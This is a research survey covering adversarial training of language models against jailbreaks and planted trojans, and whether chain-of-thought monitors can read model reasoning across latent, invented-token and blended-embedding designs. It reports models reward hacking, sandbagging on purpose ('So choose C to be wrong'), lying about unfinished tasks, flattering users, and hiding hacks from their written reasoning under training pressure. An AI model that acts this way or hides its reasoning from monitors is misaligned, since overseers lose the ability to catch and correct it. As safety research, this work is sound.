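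Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT, and a variant that needs no ordinary conversations, against three kinds of text attack on 40 harmful requests. Most of the models resisted better than before, and one trained with the variant resisted every attack. Fine-tuning on the same data without altered embeddings made no difference, so the improvement depended on the search for those embeddings. In versions of one small model, resistance to embedding attacks during training predicted resistance to GCG almost perfectly (r = 0.99). *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) considers using embedding attacks to make such predictions with little compute.

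It isn't obvious why training against small changes to embeddings should protect a model from text attacks, because replacing one token with another usually moves the embedding much further than CAT's limit. The training therefore rarely covers a real swap. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove for a simplified transformer that training against larger changes to embeddings lowers an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input. This transformer lacks the usual nonlinear steps and learns to fit linear relationships between numbers. The proof shows how the protection could carry over to text attacks, but it doesn't establish that chat models are protected this way.

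### Does the protection carry back to text?

The tests in *MixAT* are harder than the original ones because they count the model as failing on a request if any of several attacks succeeds. The attacks include GCG and PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until it works. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which the attacks succeeded, using models the researchers trained with CAT's public code. The last column shows their own method, also called MixAT, which first rephrases a request persuasively in ordinary language and then alters the embeddings of the new wording.

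| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT | Any attack, CAT | Any attack, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

CAT protects well against GCG, which adds odd tokens to a request without rewording it. It protects much less against PAIR, which changes the wording, and on Llama 3 it made no real difference. Training on text doesn't by itself avoid this problem. R2D2 reduced GCG's success on Zephyr to zero, but for 77.5 per cent of requests, at least one attack still succeeded. Models trained in either way seem to resist mainly the kind of attack they were trained against.

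Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed a simple case of this. Their training requests were mostly commands such as "Tell me", and the models learned to react to the grammar. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests that are put in the past tense or translated. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people might ask. They use another model to generate a wide variety of likely requests and apply continuous adversarial training to those, which they say makes models substantially more robust.

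MixAT gets better results, but it also makes models refuse many harmless requests, a problem that is hard to see on common benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, neither CAT nor MixAT lowered any of the four models' scores by as much as three percentage points. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal, the undefended models complied with at least 98 per cent. Compliance fell to between 42 and 52 per cent after CAT and between 40 and 74 per cent after MixAT, and a developer could hardly release a chat model that refuses half of such requests.

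Searching over text also remains expensive. When the researchers included GCG attacks in a tenth of MixAT's training, the share of requests for which at least one attack on Zephyr succeeded fell from 15 to 7.5 per cent, but the estimated training cost rose from about $11 to $80. In July 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* still gave the cost of text attacks as the reason for training on embeddings.

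### Altering hidden states instead

The developer can also make the changes deeper in the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, altered hidden states in one layer. They reasoned that hidden states represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a small change there might set off a fault whose trigger nobody has found. Some altered states don't correspond to any possible input, which makes the search easier but may waste effort on faults that can't occur.

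To test this, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama 2, each a keyword that made the model produce a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on clean text, without showing it the keywords, while altering the hidden states in the fourth of its 32 layers. This removed the trojans better than altering the embeddings did on one dataset, but worse on another. With some settings, both methods entrenched the trojans, as did random changes to the hidden states. They also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and didn't test it on jailbreaks.

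*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) aims the changes at particular harmful answers, as CAT does. In the *MixAT* tests of the released Llama 3 model trained this way, at least one attack succeeded on 40 per cent of requests. When the *MixAT* researchers repeated the training with the public code, the figure was 67.5 per cent.

None of this training is a defence against soft prompts. Casper and colleagues say they weren't trying to stop an attacker who can access the hidden states, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested only text attacks. CAT trains a model to withstand small changes to the embeddings of real words, but an attacker who can send embeddings directly can choose vectors as far from any word as they like.

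## Why written reasoning exposes long computations

Tokens limit what a model can work out between reading a question and answering it, and this limit is the main reason to expect a chain of thought to reveal anything important. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, sets out the argument.

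### From limited depth to readable reasoning

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, so in one pass it can carry out only as many dependent steps as fit into those layers. A longer text gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but a calculation that has reached the top layer can continue only through a written token.

On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer therefore has to pass long sequences of dependent steps through the written tokens of its chain of thought, which Korbak and colleagues compare to working memory. They add that by default a person can usually follow this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do. They call this combination the externalised reasoning property.

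This helps with safety only if the behaviour people most want to catch is also hard to carry out. Korbak and colleagues think it often is. For example, a model would need to plan ahead to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed. But they call the question open, because some harmful actions take little reasoning, and people are giving AI systems more tasks in which a single action could do serious damage.

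The premises depend on different properties of text:

| Premise | Does it need discrete tokens? | Does it need grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the model has limited depth | No, only a fixed number of layers | No |
| Longer serial reasoning must pass through what the model generates | No, but low capacity per token forces more of it into view | No |
| The tokens keep roughly their human meaning | Indirectly, because sampling blocks gradients during training | Yes |
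| A reader can learn about the reasoning from them | No | Yes |
| The worst behaviour requires long reasoning | No | No |

The second premise, that long computations must pass through what the model feeds back to itself, does not depend on tokens being discrete. If a model fed its final hidden state back to the bottom layer instead of a token, long computations would still have to pass through that state, but an operator could only record it, not read it.

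Discreteness matters here because it limits how much information each token can carry. If each layer of Llama 3 performed one step, a chain of 1,000 steps would take 13 passes, so the depth limit alone would require only 12 tokens between them. But a token carries at most 17 bits, so moving a 1,700-bit intermediate result from the top of the network back to the bottom takes at least 100 tokens, whereas a single hidden state could easily hold it.

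Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why models write down their reasoning. Models can't succeed at hard tasks without doing so, and on easier tasks they often do it out of something like habit, and have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but on an easy task an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of innocence. Even on a hard task, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, so a model might write out the technical steps and omit its motive.

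### Measuring what a model can compute without writing

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, because designers can define a layer however they like. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They break a computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

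Circuit depth measures how many steps a network must do in sequence, however much work it does in parallel at each step. Some problems seem to need many sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have partly random results, which shallow circuits can't solve in general if some widely believed conjectures are true.

To apply this to a language model, they mark certain points in its computation as interpretable, normally the prompt, the answer and every written token. Opaque serial depth is then

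the maximum, over all interpretable points u, of Depth(f(u)),

where f(u) is the function that computes u from other interpretable points, and Depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size for that function. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace a long computation with a short one. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the version with one billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Depth therefore grows much more slowly than size.

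The definition leaves somebody to decide what counts as interpretable, and the answer changes the result enormously. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule. A written token interrupts the opaque computation only if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand. Developers must not have added new kinds of output since then, or altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. Nor may training send gradients back through the token. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer it is roughly

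L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width (how many numbers are in a hidden state) and S the context length in tokens. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. Most of these run across the width, and one runs across the earlier positions in the text. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), the formula gives

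80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Model | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|
| 80 layers, width 8,192, context 131,072 | 6,880 |
| Twice the context | 6,960 |
| Twice the width | 7,200 |
| Twice the layers | 13,760 |
| Original model, 1,000 reasoning steps in text | 6,880 |
| Original model, 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden states | 6,880,000 |

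Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds nothing to a model's NLS depth, because every token interrupts the chain of computation. Text summaries of its work and written messages to other agents interrupt it too. If the model instead passes its hidden state from step to step, 1,000 latent steps multiply the depth by 1,000, according to Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues did this work. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Years of making ordinary models larger have changed NLS depth less than a few latent steps would.

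These figures limit how long a hidden computation could be, but they don't measure how much useful thinking a model does within that limit. They can also be misleading. For example, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it contains long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

NLS depth is also deliberately defined so that it doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the text. A company can therefore calculate it before training a model, from the design and the training plan, but the figure stays the same if the chain of thought later turns into gibberish. The rule for what interrupts the chain of computation depends mostly on where the tokens' meaning came from, so being discrete isn't enough. Invented tokens with no tie to human language are as discrete as English words, but they don't interrupt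 the chain. Images can interrupt it, even if the model handles them as continuous values, provided that it learned to produce them by imitating images people understand.

### Why sampling matters in training

The ban on sending gradients through a token may look like a technicality, but it affects what a chain of thought turns into during training. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a grader gives the answer a score R, and in the simplest version the training program changes the weights in the direction

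R × Σ ∇ log p(token i | all earlier tokens), with the sum over the tokens the model wrote.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A high score makes every token in the attempt more likely. A low score raises their probabilities less or, in versions that compare attempts, lowers them. Each gradient starts from the probability of a token the model has already drawn, and no gradient runs from a later pass back through that token to the pass that produced it. The score therefore indicates whether the whole attempt worked, but not how the fortieth token should change to be more useful for computing the forty-first.

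If hidden states replaced tokens, the training program could calculate which direction to change each of the 8,192 numbers passed on at each step to improve the final answer. Training could then adjust every step to suit the next one, and nothing would keep the result close to readable text. Sheffield and colleagues worry about this much more than about reinforcement learning, which mostly searches among texts that the model might already have written. At the start of training, those texts are in ordinary language.

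The barrier slows changes in meaning but doesn't prevent them. If a model happens to use a word in an odd way in successful attempts, reinforcement learning will make that use more common. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models rewarded only for results drifted away from readable English. A penalty on length adds to this drift, because ordinary prose is not the shortest way to store an intermediate result.

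In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of uninformative reasoning. They rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini when a reader couldn't predict its later actions from its reasoning. At first the model mostly wrote less. Later, some of its chains of thought consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". The model still drew its tokens from the same finite vocabulary, and sampling still blocked gradients, but a reader could no longer learn anything from the text.

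Ordinary training had less drastic effects in two of OpenAI's large runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Guan and colleagues found that the reasoning became more informative early on and then stayed roughly level, though the second run also had a considerable dip in the middle. The researchers acknowledge that two runs can't settle what happens with much more reinforcement learning.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

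If the bottleneck argument is right, reading a model's chain of thought should reveal more than watching what the model does. To test this, Guan and colleagues needed cases where they knew the truth without relying on the model's account of itself. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

Some of the evaluations use programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. Others add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the addition changes the answers, a good monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning. A third group uses mathematics and physics problems that experts believe have only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor must judge whether the model took one of them.

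Guan and colleagues scored each monitor by

(share of true cases it flagged) × (share of other cases it left alone).

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest work scores 0.81. One that flags work by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't improve just because a model rarely cheats, so it allows a fairer comparison between models that cheat at different rates.

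The main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking. In almost every setting, it did substantially better when given only the chain of thought than when given only the actions and final answers. It generally did best when it had all three. In one example, the prompt warned the monitored model that it wouldn't be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The model's reasoning included "So choose C to be wrong", whereas its answer alone would have looked like an honest mistake. Guan and colleagues treat the actions-only score as an estimate of how well monitors would do if models stopped reasoning in text.

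Other results also fit the bottleneck argument. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor, but it used more computation and was slightly less capable. This would make sense if the larger model does more of its work inside each pass. But OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and one of them was far from the trend.

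Guan and colleagues tested whether models would admit that they couldn't finish a task when essential tools or information were missing. Some models lied without leaving any sign in their reasoning. The researchers point out that a lie this simple probably needs no written reasoning, so the depth limit doesn't help a monitor catch it. Monitors also did very badly at noticing when a model had sided with the user in a personal dispute to please them.

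All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have had an advantage in reading other OpenAI models' reasoning. The results are also a year old. Sheffield and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors.

### Readable reasoning can still mislead

A chain of thought in perfect English can still give a false or incomplete account of why a model acted. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need full faithfulness, only enough information to predict the behaviour in question. They also argue that faithfulness isn't sufficient, because a faithful explanation in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

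Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for cases where one of these properties holds without clear evidence of the other. In the first, the open model DeepSeek-14B examined code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its hidden states associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection with the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly 42 per cent of the time, below the 53 per cent it would have scored by always answering "correct".

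The jury had a harder job than most safety monitors because it had to judge whether a technical argument was right, which takes more expertise than spotting a stated plan to cheat. It unanimously accepted one analysis that depended on a mistake about how programs find the end of a piece of text. The evidence for faithfulness was also modest, since removing a random direction changed some verdicts too. Still, the case shows that a monitor without the skill to assess a text can fail even when the text is readable.

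In the second case, the prompt included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Li and colleagues then tried seven ways of locating the hint's influence inside the model, and none isolated a compact mechanism. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence for or against the faithfulness of the written reasoning.

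A mistake at Google gives much more direct evidence that training can separate what a model writes from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

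During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the decline in mentions.

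Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating far less. But if hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the telltale features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading the reasoning could have caught many of them, but it would not have reliably shown whether the problem was getting better or worse.

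The accident is compatible with the bottleneck argument. A model can probably choose many shortcuts without writing out a long chain of steps. If so, it mentioned them only out of habit, and the penalty weakened that habit. But the change wasn't visible in any of the structural safeguards, since the model's vocabulary, number of layers and NLS depth were the same at the end of the run as at the beginning.

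Guan and colleagues had deliberately tried something similar, with a weaker effect. They penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including reward hacking, and saw a small decline in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the penalty had little effect because the topics seldom came up in training. A penalty is likely to do more harm in a training run where the model often hacks, which is also where a developer has the most reason to want one.

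Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but not all of it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers can also make its reasoning look more acceptable. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend an absolute ban on training on the reasoning. They say a developer might decide it was worthwhile if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. Google's run didn't meet that condition, because the signs of hacking increased while the mentions of it fell.

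## Reasoning in hidden states, blended embeddings and invented tokens

Ordinary chains of thought are both discrete and grounded in human language, so we can't tell from them which property makes reasoning readable. Three experimental designs help to separate the two. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract CoT), in which models reason in newly invented tokens. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces each token with a blend of word embeddings. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which feeds the model's whole hidden state back to it.

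| | Grounded in human language | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Ordinary chain of thought | Abstract CoT |
| Continuous | Soft Thinking (partly grounded) | Coconut |

Each design shows how the absence of one property affects a reader. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the three teams used different models and training.

### Feeding back the hidden state

Coconut uses a model's final hidden state, which Hao and colleagues call a continuous thought, as the input embedding at the next position. An ordinary model discards this state when it draws a token. In Coconut, the model reads a question and a marker that starts the hidden reasoning, then feeds its final hidden state back in for a fixed number of steps. A second marker returns it to ordinary tokens, and it writes its answer.

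The researchers first train the model on worked solutions in text. They then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. At each stage they score only the text that follows the thoughts. Gradients run from that text back through all the thoughts, and the training does not reward a thought for resembling the written step it replaced.

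Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens and thoughts per question in brackets. For the fourth column, they removed the written steps in the same stages without replacing them with thoughts.

| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Staged training, no thoughts | Trained on answers only |
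|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 42.9 (25.0) | 34.1 (8.2) | 21.6 (2.3) | 16.5 (2.2) |
| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 98.8 (92.5) | 99.8 (9.0) | 99.9 (3.0) | 93.8 (3.0) |
| ProsQA (logic with many dead ends) | 77.5 (49.4) | 97.0 (14.2) | 95.5 (8.2) | 76.7 (8.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut needed a third as many steps as written reasoning but got fewer answers right. On ProsQA it did far better than written reasoning, but so did the model with no thoughts, so most of that gain came from the training. The model had to learn from written reasoning first, with continuous thoughts replacing it in stages. A model trained with continuous thoughts from the start got only 14.4 per cent of the arithmetic problems right.

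Coconut has not yet worked well on larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on models of up to four billion weights, which is still small. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), a Llama model of one billion weights scored 35.7 per cent on arithmetic with Coconut and 59.4 per cent with written reasoning. Another team had reported 45.3 per cent for Coconut on the same model.

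The thoughts are partly readable. A researcher can multiply one by the matrix that the model uses to score its next token, and see which words score highest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for Coconut and a related method called CODI, looking for the steps of a correct solution. They found a full set in 65 to 93 per cent of the arithmetic problems that the models got right, if they also allowed numbers from the question. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8 per cent of the time. They warn that this readability may result from training on written solutions, and that models which learn to reason in hidden states from the beginning could be much harder to read. Coconut belongs in the ungrounded cell of the table because nothing in its design preserves the meaning of words, but the versions tested so far seem to have inherited some of that meaning.

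### Sixty-four invented tokens

Ramji and colleagues at IBM added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, named with letters and given random embeddings. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens and then answers in ordinary text. In their example, the model responds to a question about a car journey with a string that begins C, AE, F, A.

The new tokens are useless at first, so a warm-up trains the model to store useful information at their positions. Each training sequence contains a question, a written solution, a random string of the new tokens, and the answer, in that order. The new tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so anything in the solution that helps with the answer must pass through the hidden states at the new tokens' positions. Next, the model generates a string of the new tokens from the question alone and is trained to give the right answer after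 it. The researchers run this cycle three times, and after the first round the model chooses the tokens itself.

Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model as the grader. As with ordinary reasoning, gradients never pass through the choice of a token.

Using Abstract CoT, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, scored 90.8 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems and used 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6 per cent and used 1,671 tokens. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the model did slightly better with invented tokens than with words. Ramji and colleagues found similar results on models with three and four billion weights, and ran some further tests on one with 32 billion.

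The savings were smaller on hard problems. With the invented tokens, the model scored 24.4 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 25.6 per cent with words, but it still produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be invented, so the model could still work through the problem in more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text. These results are weak evidence that a short invented string can replace thousands of words of difficult reasoning.

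The invented tokens do seem to matter on the easier problems. Shuffling them lowered the score on the 500 problems from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, so the model was using their order as well as the extra computing time.

In some ways this channel is more restrictive than English. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 64, so it carries at most six bits, compared with about 17 for a Llama 3 token, and a full string of 128 tokens carries at most 768 bits. An operator can also log every token, but can't learn anything by reading the log directly, because the tokens have only the meanings they acquired in training. Reasoning in discrete tokens is therefore not always readable.

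Ramji and colleagues recommend the method for settings where nobody needs to read the intermediate reasoning. They also suggest studying the tokens as a new way to monitor models. A small alphabet would make this easier, since an analyst could record which tokens appear with which kinds of problem. But the analyst would have to infer what the tokens mean from these patterns, and further training could change their meanings.

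### Blends of word embeddings

Soft Thinking does the reverse: it gives up discrete tokens but stays close to words. Instead of drawing one token at random, Zhang and colleagues use the tokens' probabilities as weights:

next input = Σ p(k) e(k), with the sum over the vocabulary,

where p(k) is the probability of token k and e(k) its embedding. In the earlier two-number example, " red" was at (1.0, 2.0) and " blue" at (3.0, 2.5). If the model gives " blue" a probability of 0.6 and " red" 0.4, the next input is (2.2, 2.3), which belongs to neither word. In practice, the researchers blend only the 10 or 15 likeliest tokens. When the likeliest token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model goes back to drawing tokens and writes its answer.

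This needs no training, so no gradients pass through the reasoning steps. It works on an existing model because a blend, unlike a raw hidden state, always lies among the embeddings of real words. When Zhang and colleagues fed hidden states back to QwQ-32B without training it to use them, the model solved none of the problems on two benchmarks and always ran to the length limit. They explain that large models usually have separate tables for input and output, so a final hidden state is in the wrong space to serve as an input.

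The model was not trained on blended embeddings, and over a long run it can start repeating itself. To prevent this, the method ends the reasoning once the model's predictions have been very confident for many steps in a row. On AIME 2024, this rule raised QwQ-32B's score from 73.3 to 83.3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on models of 32 and 70 billion weights, far larger than those used for Coconut. It raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points and made correct solutions 12 to 22 per cent shorter. They reported the best of several settings for Soft Thinking, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

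One can read this kind of reasoning by writing down the most likely token at each step. For 43 × 34, this gives a normal English explanation of 96 tokens, compared with 157 for ordinary reasoning. How accurately the transcript records the reasoning depends on how much the model uses the other tokens in the blend.

### One path or several

Hao et al. and Zhang et al. both argue that continuous reasoning lets a model explore several paths at once. If so, a monitor that reads only the most likely words would miss the other paths.

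Hao and colleagues looked for this in ProsQA, where the model has to find a route through a network of invented categories. They interrupted Coconut after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one example, after one thought, the model gave the most likely of four options a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a category reached through a different option. They compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program examines all the branches at one level before going deeper.

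In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Soft Thinking. They took nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared what the model predicted after the blend, after only the blend's most likely token, and after only its second most likely token. The predictions after the blend were almost the same as those after the most likely token, and often had almost nothing in common with those after the second. They also blended pairs of tokens that led in different directions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Both directions were visible in the first two or three layers, but the second then faded.

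This makes Soft Thinking behave much like a model that always picks the most likely token, which often gives worse results than sampling from the model's probabilities. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Words, drawn at random | Words, always the likeliest | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
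| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary reasoning on all three models, although Zhang and colleagues had reported gains on two of them. The stopping rule may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues describe the method without it, and QwQ-32B also did worse than ordinary reasoning on AIME 2024 when Zhang and colleagues left the rule out. For the last column, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of each blend, which raised the scores to between 0.4 and 1.1 points above those for ordinary reasoning.

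If the model mostly ignores everything except the most likely token, a transcript of those tokens records nearly all of what it passes from step to step. But the models in this study had never been trained on blends. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) already applies reinforcement learning to Soft Thinking, and a model trained this way might learn to use the rest of the blend.

Coconut models do train on their continuous thoughts, so these findings may not apply to them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the search claim more directly by cutting the thoughts short. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts. They also trained models that could answer with or without thoughts, so that both modes learned from the same data, and Coconut's advantage on these two tests disappeared. ProsQA was the main evidence that continuous thoughts carry out a search, but the models didn't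 need the thoughts to do well on it. The models may still do some searching when the thoughts are available, or while reading the question.

Soft Thinking and Abstract CoT together suggest that grounding in familiar words, not discreteness, makes reasoning readable. Readers can follow Soft Thinking's continuous blends of words fairly easily, but Abstract CoT's invented tokens mean nothing to them despite being discrete. Discreteness may still help preserve grounding, because it keeps gradients from reshaping each step to suit the next. Soft Thinking, as Zhang and colleagues tested it, avoids this reshaping only because it involves no training.

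### Readable text with a hidden channel

A model can also write ordinary text and pass hidden states back to itself at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, published such a design in August. The model draws a token as usual, but the next input combines that token's embedding e with the final hidden state h from the step before:

next input = (W h) × σ(G e).

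W and G are tables of learned numbers, σ turns each entry of its input into a number between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the word controls how much of each part gets through.

Training on this directly would be slow, because each position has to wait for the one before it. Wang and colleagues therefore run each training text through the model two or three times, and each pass uses the hidden states from the previous pass, shifted by one position. To save computation, they do this for only the last quarter of training. Gradients flow through the hidden states from later passes to earlier ones, and blocking them made the results worse.

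They trained models with one billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best version scored 70.7 per cent on GSM8k and 49.0 per cent on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 68.4 and 46.4 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. It also slightly beat an ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens, though not on either of two programming tests. Training took about 50 per cent more computation, but running the model took almost no more.

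Before the instruction training, the model's written reasoning also became shorter in many cases. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because a model that can keep intermediate results in its hidden state doesn't have to write as many of them down. The effect weakened after training on ordinary written solutions, which may have taught the model to write out every step again.

This design could mislead a monitor more easily than Coconut, whose missing text is obvious. A full-bandwidth model leaves a log of normal English, but the text is no longer the only way the model can carry a long computation forward, so reading the log may no longer be enough to understand why the model acted as it did. An investigator who has the tokens and the weights can still recover the hidden states. In a test on four solutions, three passes over the text reproduced the model's stored attention data to within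 about 1.2 per cent.

### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models begin with a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly until it becomes an answer, instead of writing from left to right. How much of this process a person can read depends on what the model passes from one revision to the next. According to Redwood Research, LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens, so every intermediate draft is text. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, also passes a vector for each position.

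In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied those vectors. Each starts as a blend of word embeddings weighted by probability, as in Soft Thinking. If nobody can interpret the vectors, the estimated limit on the model's opaque serial depth over 48 revisions is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes from left to right. The ratio falls to 1.1 if people can interpret them.

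Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more realistic by restricting each blend to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither restriction reduced the model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests. The tokens above 3 per cent were mostly guesses at what the final text would contain at or near the same position. Monitors also did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. The lower figure therefore seems more realistic for this model, and its vectors are another case of continuous reasoning that stays close to words.

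It is still harder to work out how the model reached its answer, because later words can influence earlier ones and any word can change between revisions. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much more opaque. Redwood Research is more pessimistic and expects this kind of interpretation to become less effective as models grow. It also suspects that, even in diffusion models that pass on only tokens, the reasoning will be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

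### Agents that exchange hidden states

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that send each other messages, normally in text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys methods that send embeddings, hidden states or attention caches instead. An attention cache stores data that lets a model look back at earlier positions without recomputing them. One reason to send such data is that a short text message may leave out the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives it considered.

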